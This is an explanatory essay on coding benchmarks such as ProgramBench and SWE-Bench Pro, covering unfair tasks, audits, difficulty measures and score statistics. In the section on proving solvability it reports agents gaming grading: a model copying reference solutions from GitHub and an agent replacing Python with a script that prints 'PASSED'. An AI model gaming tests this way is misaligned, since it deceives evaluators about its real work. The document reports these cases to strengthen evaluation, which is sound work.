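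This shows that an answer exists, but not that an agent could find it. The forum post's extreme example is a program that behaves differently when it receives one secret string. Such a program would meet every condition in the argument, but if the string were eight lowercase letters, trying every possibility at a thousand per second would take more than six years.

The team accepts that a feature with no visible trace would be nearly impossible to discover. They say they checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. The seqtk example contradicts that finding, unless the program lists the two subcommands when someone runs it. The post is more convincing about seqtk because it names the exact subcommands, which anyone with the task can check, whereas the paper reports the result of reviewing almost 250,000 tests in one sentence. The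 undocumented subcommands make one task unfair and cast some doubt on the audit, but they are weak evidence about the other 199 tasks. The team could easily fix this by adding the tests of these subcommands to the list of ignored tests.

In the audit, the team also looked for tests that depend on small rounding differences. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of operations can change the last digits. In most languages, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A careful reimplementation could therefore fail a test that compares every digit. The team found five programs where this might matter, including a terminal calculator and a molecular simulator, but found no tests that relied on these digits.

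MirrorCode's developers instead vetted their first programs by hand for fairness. Yang and colleagues rejected that approach because people disagree about which details matter. The eighth decimal place of a result, for example, doesn't matter to most users but could matter to someone calculating a satellite's path. Yang and colleagues' rule is easier to apply consistently, but it also requires agents to copy behaviour that no user cares about.

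By November 2026 the best model had rebuilt about a fifth of the programs, so at least some of the benchmark can be solved. The dispute remains unsettled for the programs that no model has rebuilt.

Yang told Snorkel AI that some people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Most of its tasks turned out to be solvable, but some were unfair, even though experts had screened them.

### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

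OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the tasks most likely to be defective. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set. The true share could be higher, since a task that o3 solved every time may have tests that accept wrong answers.

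In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one change to SymPy fixed three problems with the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three. OpenAI says models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

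Three experts had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, when OpenAI put the benchmark together. A reviewer who reads a description alongside the developers' solution can easily fail to notice what the description leaves out.

Models still pass many of the defective tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 87.6% for Opus 4.7, or about 438 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the group of 82, so Opus must have passed at least 20 of the tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible for anyone.

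Some of these passes may be good guesses, but others probably come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. A model's success therefore proves that a submission can pass the tests, but not that the task gives an agent enough information. Similarly, a model that had memorized seqtk's source code could include `kfreq` without finding it in the program.

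### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, confirmed that 200 were broken. Human engineers judged 249 to be broken. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails.

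Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a repaired version that Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October. They changed 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. The table counts each task once, under its main defect:

| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | Too low |
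| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Together, the repaired and removed tasks make up 66% of the original set, but they weren't necessarily all unsolvable. Most changes in the first row only adjusted the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite.

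One repaired task concerns vuls, a tool that looks for security weaknesses in installed software. When vuls can't read the name of a Mac application, it has to use the name of the application's folder. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`, and the instructions didn't say to remove `.app`. None of the agents tested on the original task passed. After the team added the missing rule to the instructions, all five agents tested on the revised task passed.

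Dan and colleagues checked revised instructions by giving them to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept a revision only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. They did not change tests to suit the instructions, and they removed tasks with faulty tests. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

They examined 27 of the instruction repairs more closely. Every agent had failed 18 of these tasks before the repair, and all the frontier agents solved 15 of the 18 afterwards. Grading faults had also caused failures. On the old version, 44 attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the agent had edited a file that the grading software also tried to change. No attempt failed for that reason after the repair.

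The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, and every task was solved by at least one system. That score could be slightly too high, because the team had used failed attempts by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find defective tasks, which made them more likely to fix or remove a task that one of those models had failed. But the effect is probably small, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and Kimi K3 scored 97.5%, and the team didn't use either model's attempts to find defects.

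That search flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of instructions, tests and solutions had not flagged, though the engineers still had to check whether each one was faulty. Dan and colleagues explain that some faults stay hidden until an agent is good enough to submit sensible code that the tests reject. This is a particular problem for benchmarks with scores near zero. If every submission to ProgramBench fails dozens of tests for good reasons, nobody notices an unfair test among them.

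Benchmarks therefore also need repairs after release. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks whose requirements were unstable or unclear. Users had reported some of these problems, and others had come up in the benchmark's own runs. The update also removed eight tasks, two of them because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

### New tasks in ProgramBench Vetted

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, from August 2026, is a set of 50 new tasks of the same kind as ProgramBench's, run in the same harness with the same settings. Vetto had audited the original tasks and found duplicate tests, leaks, opportunities to cheat and problems with fairness. Vetto says the new tasks are meant to give scores that better reflect how much of a program works, not to be harder.

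The original team used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the tests. Vetto uses five frontier models in up to 15 separate runs per program, then merges tests that check the same behaviour. Without merging, a feature that several models tested would count several times in a partial score.

Other agents review each task. Judges try it and score it, repair agents fix the faults the judges find and send the task back, and some agents try to cheat. If repeated repairs fail, a person examines the task and can fix it, reject it or give the repair agent instructions. People make the final decisions.

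These checks could catch a problem like the one in seqtk, but the method also creates more chances for it to arise. The models that write the tests still see the source code, and 15 runs are more likely than one to turn up an obscure feature. If the documentation doesn't mention that feature, the reviewers have to notice, or the task will be unfair. Since all 50 tasks are new, the project doesn't show which of the original 200 are fair.

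### What counts as proof that a task is solvable

The easiest way to prove that a task can be solved is to show that a reference solution passes the task's tests. Anyone can check this without running a model. *Auditing DeepSWE* (2026) describes applying each of DeepSWE's reference solutions and running the grading software on it.

But a passing reference solution is only weak evidence that a task is fair. It shows that the tests accept at least one answer, which someone who sees only the instructions may be unable to produce. SWE-bench's builders selected tasks whose reference solutions passed, yet 82 of those in the Verified set have serious defects. In a pylint task, the reference solution passes because it contains the function `get_annotation`, a name the developers chose themselves.

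A person who completes the task from the same information as the agent provides much better evidence that it can be solved. The blind check in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is so useful because the second engineer could not rely on knowledge from the original solution. On ProgramBench, a fair check would also have to keep the person offline and away from the source code. The person should not already know the program well, or they might implement an undocumented feature from memory. A failed attempt proves little, since people also give up, make mistakes or lack the right background.

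A model's success can show that a task is solvable, even one that would take a person months. This check requires no extra runs, because the benchmark has to run models anyway, but someone has to rule out memory and cheating. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also showed that an agent could pass under the old grading without touching the project's code, by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version blocks the internet and grades each submission on a clean machine, though neither measure can stop a model from using what it remembers from training.

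A developer could also work on a task with an AI agent, perhaps deciding which behaviour to investigate while the agent writes the code. This would take far less time than working alone. Yang and colleagues suggest using ProgramBench to study this kind of guidance. If the pair succeeded without outside information, the task would be solvable under the benchmark's rules. A record of the developer's contributions would also show what the agent had lacked. For instance, if the developer only had to say "try a file with a missing bracket", the agent's problem was poor exploration rather than a lack of programming skill.

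Stored results offer partial evidence that a task can be solved, even when nobody has finished it. For each hidden test, researchers can check whether any submission has passed it. If different attempts at gron have between them passed all 224 tests, then each test can be passed on its own, and the tests can't contradict each other because the original program passes them all. Researchers can then inspect by hand any tests that no submission has passed. On seqtk, these would probably include the tests of the two undocumented subcommands, unless a model had memorized those subcommands.

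### Why people rarely test the longest tasks

When repairs take an hour, a benchmark builder can pay several engineers to attempt every task. This becomes very expensive when tasks take weeks. SWE-Marathon estimates that one expert attempt at all 20 of its tasks would take between 800 and 8,000 hours in total. If ProgramBench's tasks took two working weeks on average, one attempt at all 200 would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. By comparison, the whole engineering review of SWE-Bench Pro took 404 hours.

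Each task would also need several attempts, because developers differ widely in speed and knowledge and a single failure could be due to the choice of person. Few people can rebuild both a database and a video converter, so the benchmark's builders would have to find specialists for many of the programs. Some participants would quit partway through a month of copying a program that already exists. If the builders then changed the tests, a submission that had passed might now fail.

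Benchmark makers can save time by testing people on a sample of tasks, including some that every model has failed, and checking the rest with reference solutions and reviews. At two weeks per task, a sample of 20 ProgramBench tasks would still take about 1,600 hours. The sample would give a rough idea of how many tasks are unfair, but could easily miss a defect that affects only one task in 200.

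### When a hundred attempts all fail

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) says that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable agent. It advises builders to recheck the task's instructions and grading.

The article gives an example of how much such faults can lower a score, although not to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied too much at random to be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the rise came from fixing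 the faults.

The rule suits the tests the article mainly discusses, which companies build to improve their own products. The article recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. A frontier model should be able to do most simple tasks at least once in 100 attempts, so failing all 100 is a reason to suspect the task. Most of ProgramBench's programs take much more work to rebuild, so every model available at launch could fail even a fair task. For example, all nine models failed to rebuild cmatrix, but GPT-5.5 rebuilt it a week later.

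ProgramBench's launch results also come from far fewer attempts, with nine models each trying every task once. If every model had a 10% chance of rebuilding a particular program, all nine would still fail 39% of the time. Even 100 failures don't rule out a small chance of success, because an agent that solves a task 1% of the time will fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time.

Making 100 attempts is often too expensive for long tasks. Running Opus 4.7 100 times on each of the 200 ProgramBench tasks would cost about $76,000 at its average cost. Running it 100 times on just gotree, the biology toolkit in MirrorCode, would cost about $25,000, based on the price of its run on that program. A benchmark builder could instead spend that $25,000 on an engineer who reads the failed attempts and tries the task for several weeks.

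## Measuring difficulty and the information in a score of zero

If a task is solvable and fairly graded, a failure is evidence that the task was too hard for the agent, but it doesn't show by how much. Today's models score zero both on a program that next month's model will rebuild and on one that no model will rebuild for years. To tell such programs apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty that still works when every model fails.

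### Hours of human work

The best-known measure of a task's difficulty is the time a person needs to complete it. METR uses this to calculate a model's time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon refers to the expert's time, and the agent usually takes several times less.

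METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, with the same instructions as the agents, and averages the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

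The curve doesn't show the large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

An extra hour of human work also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A rise in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

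The human times are rough too. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling choices, estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a task has no successful human attempt, METR relies on an expert's guess, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four.

These problems are worst for the strongest models, because METR had few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger collection nearly saturated. No task in the collection took more than 30 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

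The estimates become unstable near that limit. METR's standard method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, because a better record on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the estimate to about seven hours.

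METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

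The time a task takes a person doesn't capture every kind of difficulty. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A person might spend a week designing an evaluation or writing a program, but current models are much better at writing programs, where they can check their own work as they go.

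### Weeks of work that an agent mostly finished

Even among programming tasks, those that take people a long time don't always produce low scores. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe 22 tasks in which an agent builds software from a published standard, such as a decoder for zip files or a program that reads C code. Each needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which they estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15.

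METR's curve would suggest a much lower score for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% time horizon was 12 hours, and its 80% time horizon was just over one hour. A curve through those two points gives it about a 25% chance of completing an 80-hour task, which is two working weeks. METR had no tasks that long, so the mismatch doesn't refute the curve. But a week of work on METR's tasks and a week of work on SWE-AGI's are clearly not equally hard for a model.

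SWE-AGI helps the agent by providing the full standard, a fixed list of functions to write and 10% of the tests. The agent can also submit its program repeatedly until the grading software reports that all the hidden tests pass, whereas an agent on ProgramBench submits once. A person would probably spend much of those weeks reading the standard and typing, which models do quickly. The agents wrote in MoonBit, a new language with little existing code to copy, but their models were probably trained on similar programs in other languages.

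The human estimates may also be too high, since they come from the amount and complexity of the code and not from timing anyone.

ProgramBench has the opposite mismatch. The original pingu, the program that prints a cartoon penguin, has only 212 lines. A programmer might rebuild most of it in a day, but none of the nine models tested at launch passed all of pingu's tests.

Models also differ greatly on the same SWE-AGI tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 solved all six of the easiest, but of the six weaker models that Zhang and colleagues tested, most solved no more than two. An estimate of how long the tasks take a human can't predict both results, so it has to be combined with results from particular models.

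### Ratings from programming contests

Programming contests measure difficulty by who solves each problem, which avoids timing anyone. Codeforces, a website that runs such contests, rates both contestants and problems on one scale. A contestant with rating R solves a problem with rating D with a probability of roughly

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

When the two ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. A contestant rated 400 points below the problem has a chance of about 9%.

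LiveCodeBench Pro applies this system to models, treating each one as a contestant on problems from Codeforces and two international championships. When it came out in June 2025, the best model working without tools solved 53% of the medium problems in one attempt and none of the hard ones.

The ratings have risen a lot since GPT-5. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that tracks published results, lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. The scale runs from about 800 for a novice to about 3800 for the best humans. By the formula, GPT-5 would solve a problem rated 3000 about 0.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34%. On ten such problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would probably both score zero. Their ratings can still differ by 263 points because the ratings also depend on easier problems.

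Current percentages for the hard problems alone are harder to find than overall ratings, partly because some developers don't report them. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a model released that March, gives LiveCodeBench Pro results only for easy and medium problems, so readers can't tell whether the model has begun to solve hard ones.

Ratings also become unreliable at the top. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) tested models on 53 problems from Codeforces's second division, which is for less advanced contestants. The best models did so well that the paper warns their ratings may be statistical outliers and not directly comparable with those of people. When a model solves almost every problem, the results can't show how high its rating should be.

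ProgramBench has no such ratings, because they require many people to attempt the same tasks.

### Pass rates across a panel of models

Without human results, a benchmark builder can run several models on each task and measure its difficulty by the share that succeed. This adds little work because the builder has to test models anyway. Stanford's AIMS lab has published such results for each task in ProgramBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in a table covering 12 models and 15 sets of runs.

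A pass rate depends on which models are in the panel, so adding five weak models makes every task look harder. The rate also depends heavily on luck when each model makes only one attempt.

Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and split the variation in outcomes by source. Differences between tasks explained 32% of it, differences between models 2.7% and differences between harnesses 0.3%. Nearly all of the remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. Some of that may come from particular models having trouble with particular tasks, which can't be separated from chance because each combination had only one counted attempt. Either way, a single run is poor evidence of how hard a task is.

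When every model fails every task, the pass rate doesn't measure difficulty. At ProgramBench's launch, the pass rate was zero for both pingu and FFmpeg, although the best attempt at pingu passed nearly all of its tests and the best attempt at FFmpeg passed very few.

### One scale for tasks and models

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with the problem of a changing panel. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, on one scale. The usual formula is

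P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, a model two units above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two units below it succeeds 12% of the time.

METR's curve and the contest formula have the same shape. Both take difficulty from human results, whereas item response theory can estimate it from the models' own results. That estimate also depends on which models failed. A weak model's failure barely changes it, because the formula already assigns that failure a high probability.

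Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which treats whole benchmarks much as the formula treats tasks. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. On this scale GPT-5 is at 150. The table shows the nine models from ProgramBench's launch, with their average share of tests passed:

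| Model | ECI | Confidence interval | ProgramBench tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 153.5 to 163.9 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 163.8 | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3 to 163.1 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 150.3 to 160.2 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.7 | 146.1 to 157.9 | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.0 | 145.8 to 155.0 | 16.9% |
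| GPT-5 mini | 145.8 | 143.1 to 151.5 | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 139.2 to 148.8 | 30.0% |

The nine models span 13 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and all had a resolved rate of zero.

The last column also shows a limit of the index. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest ECI of the nine but passed almost twice as many tests as either of the small GPT models. GPT-5.4 is level with Opus 4.7 on the index but passed fewer tests than Sonnet 4.6. A single ability score can't represent a behavior, such as GPT-5.4's early stopping, that matters on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. ProgramBench also ran GPT-5.4 at its default effort, while Epoch AI's data include runs at higher effort.

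A high ECI doesn't mean a model meets any particular standard of work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Item response theory can't pinpoint the difficulty, b, of a task that every model has failed. A higher assumed difficulty always fits the failures better, so the data give a minimum for b but no best estimate. Similarly, the ability of a model that has failed every task could be just below the difficulty of the easiest task or far below it.

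### How much a hard task can reveal

The formula also shows how much a task can reveal about a model's ability. Statisticians call this quantity the information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

It is the square of the curve's slope, aP(1 − P), divided by the variance of a single pass or fail, P(1 − P). A task is informative when a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success. With a = 1, the information at different chances of success is:

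| Chance of success | Information | Tasks needed to match one solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 250 |

Two hundred tasks that a model solves 1% of the time carry about as much information as eight that it solves half the time. A large benchmark that is expensive to run can therefore reveal less about the models available at the time than a short test of suitable difficulty. The formula is symmetrical, so tasks solved 99% of the time are as uninformative as those solved 1% of the time.

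Researchers call the loss of information at the low end a floor effect. Suppose a model's ability rises by two units. Its chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.7% on very hard tasks and from 10% to 45% on easier ones. With 200 tasks of each kind, the expected number of successes goes from 0.2 to 1.5 on the harder set and from 20 to 90 on the easier set. The improved model would still have about a 23% chance of scoring zero on the harder set.

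The tasks in a real benchmark differ in difficulty, so models start to solve the easiest ones while still failing the rest. A builder can deliberately include some tasks near current models' ability for this reason. Partial credit also reduces the floor effect, as with the points that Mang and colleagues award on FrontierCS or the share of tests passed on ProgramBench.

### What zero out of 200 supports

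If a model's average chance of solving a task is p, and the tasks are independent, its chance of failing all 200 tasks is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so a score of zero out of 200 rules out higher success rates with the usual 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

The limit applies to tasks drawn the same way, attempted once each, with the same harness and settings. For ProgramBench, that means other open-source programs that meet its selection rules. The limit doesn't apply to bug fixes, or to the same programs with visible tests.

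It also applies only to the average. A model could have a 50% chance on two of the 200 programs and none on the others. Its average would be 0.5%, and it would still score zero a quarter of the time. For any one program, a single failed attempt is almost no evidence:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

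At launch, the nine models together failed 1,800 times, but their attempts at the same program are not independent. If one model fails on FFmpeg, for example, the next is likely to fail on it too. It would therefore be wrong to put 1,800 into the same calculation and report a limit of 0.17% for the whole group.

Resolved rates can't rank models that all score zero. If one model had a 1% chance of solving each task and another had a 0.1% chance, both would still score zero in about 11% of comparisons on a 200-task benchmark.

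One success isn't enough to establish a ranking either. If two models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds when only one of them solves a task. The same model would solve all five of five such tasks about 6% of the time, and all six of six about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a model must therefore resolve at least six tasks to be reliably ahead of a model that resolves none. GPT-5.5 resolved only one, cmatrix, which didn't show that it had a higher resolved rate than Opus 4.7. The almost-resolved tasks did separate them at the highest effort setting tested, with 27 for GPT-5.5 and nine for Opus 4.7. Even if no task appeared in both groups, equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

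A score of zero provides some evidence about contamination. Press (2026), one of the creators of SWE-bench, rejects the complaint that SWE-bench and ProgramBench are invalid because they use public programs. He argues that initial scores near 0% show that models haven't memorised the answers. This is convincing for complete programs, since a model that had memorised gron's source code should be able to rebuild gron. But a model may have memorised parts of a program and still fail. The argument also covers only the models that scored near zero, and later models may have been trained on more of the answers.

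### Choosing the tasks that models failed

A benchmark can also start at zero because its builder kept only the tasks that a model had failed. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, and a model has a 30% chance of solving each one. The model tries each task once and solves about 300. The builder keeps the other 700 and announces a score of 0%. If the same model tries those 700 again, it solves about 210, so its score rises to about 30% even though the model hasn't changed.

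The effect is smaller when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the 1,000 tasks are impossible for the model and it solves the rest 60% of the time, so its average is still 30%. After one attempt, the builder keeps the 500 impossible tasks and about 200 of the others. On a rerun the model solves about 120 of the 700, or 17%. In general,

expected rerun score = average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

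where p is the model's chance of success on each candidate task. If the builder in this example keeps only tasks that the model has failed four times, about 13 of the solvable ones remain and the rerun score drops to 1.5%. In the first example, where every task has the same 30% chance, requiring more failures doesn't help. The rerun score is 30% however many times the model has failed.

Choosing tasks because a model fails them also raises the share of broken tasks. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are broken and the model solves 70% of the sound ones on a single attempt, it fails all 50 broken tasks and 285 sound ones, so the share of broken tasks rises from 5% to about 15%. This is one reason OpenAI found so many defects among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently.

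Many benchmarks use some form of this selection. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, accepted a question only if the frontier models of the time failed it, according to AfterQuery, a company that makes data for AI developers. A task qualified for the 51-task Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2 if at least two of five model families failed it. Even so, Dan and colleagues report scores of 52.9% to 98.0% on that split.

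*Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) uses a milder rule on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python exercises. The model under study solved 223 of them in all 16 attempts, leaving no room for a new method to improve its results there. So the paper reports results on the other 155, on which the model averaged 39.6%, compared with 75.5% on the full set. This rule is meant to find tasks with room for improvement, and the paper gives the starting score, so readers won't mistake it for zero.

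*BenchEvolver* (2026) starts with contest problems that frontier models already solve, has a model rewrite them to be harder, and filters the new versions against a panel of models. The resulting benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, has 91 problems, of which 64 are rewritten and the rest are hard originals. Eight models scored between 27.5% and 62.6%, close to the 50% at which a task is most informative.

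ProgramBench's zeros are unlikely to come from choosing tasks because a model had failed them. Its published selection rules concern the programming language and whether the program works offline, and nine models from three companies failed the original tasks. If its builders had kept only the tasks that one model failed by bad luck, some of the other eight would have solved a few of them.

### Advice on difficulty at launch

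Benchmark builders have had good reasons to aim for low initial scores. Most benchmarks now saturate within months, and even very good ones last only a year or two, according to a speaker in Epoch AI's podcast transcript *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. In *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, Konwinski (2024) compared a good benchmark to a test that fails until somebody writes the code to pass it. He wrote that the best models should do very poorly at first so that researchers work on what is missing. His example was SWE-bench, where the leading score was then 12.5%.

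Press, quoted in Chen's *State of Benchmarks*, goes further and advises imagining benchmarks on which systems would score "-200% at launch". This impossible score stands for questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good.

Such a benchmark has plenty of headroom, but for a long time its scores can't distinguish models or show that they are improving. Wei's *Successful language model evals* gives more moderate advice, that a benchmark shouldn't saturate too quickly and should have at least 1,000 examples to limit noise. At a score of 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent tasks, 3.5 with 200 and 11 with 22. SWE-AGI's 22 tasks are too few to show reliably that the model that solved 19 is better than the one that solved 15. But few builders would have the resources to make 1,000 tasks that take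 weeks.

shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that low scores at launch are the wrong goal. If a builder keeps only the 30% of tasks that a frontier model got wrong, the benchmark starts at 0%, but an equally good new model whose errors are independent of the first one's would score 70%. The post concedes that real models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the jump smaller. But even a partial effect makes scores rise faster than ability, and people learn to ignore large gains.

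According to the post, benchmark builders should ask what would raise the score most easily, and whether that is the skill they meant to measure. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. The two best agents mostly trained it on the output of stronger models, which a company building frontier models can't do because no stronger model exists. A low starting score would not have revealed that shortcut.

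Benchmark builders who still want to select tasks that a model failed can rerun the same model on those tasks before launch and publish the second score as the baseline.

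## Tracking progress from near zero to nearly solved

SWE-bench and ProgramBench both started at or near zero. SWE-bench's score history is now almost complete, while ProgramBench's covers only its first few months.

### Two score histories

Scores from different testers don't form a single series, even when they come from the same tasks. The leaderboard on ProgramBench's website shows the benchmark team's own runs, which mostly used each model's default effort. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran the models in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) at maximum effort. For SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent for most models and kept the developers' default settings, except for the token limit. OpenAI and its later audit cite the best scores at the time from any source.

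| Benchmark | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | Under 2% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | 2024 | 12.5% | Konwinski |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) | Vals AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | September 2026 | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) | Vals AI |
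| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% (GPT-5) | OpenAI |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Eight months later | 80.3% | OpenAI |
| ProgramBench, resolved | Launch, May 2026 | 0% | ProgramBench team |
| ProgramBench, resolved | 11 May 2026 | 0.5% (GPT-5.5) | ProgramBench team |
| ProgramBench, resolved | June 2026 | 2.0% (Claude Fable 5) | Vals AI |
| ProgramBench, resolved | September 2026 | 7.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Vals AI |
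| ProgramBench, resolved | November 2026 | 19% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Highest reported |
| ProgramBench, almost resolved | Launch, May 2026 | 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) | ProgramBench team |
| ProgramBench, almost resolved | 11 May 2026 | 13.5% (GPT-5.5) | ProgramBench team |
| ProgramBench, almost resolved | October 2026 | 70.5% | Highest reported |

Some of these increases reflect other changes as well as better models. Between 2024 and 2025, the usual benchmark changed from the full SWE-bench to the Verified subset, from which reviewers had removed many unfair tasks. On ProgramBench, part of the rise from zero to 2.0% may come from Vals AI's higher effort setting. The two ProgramBench scores also follow one family of models and weren't necessarily records, as Fable 5.1 ranked third of 66 models.

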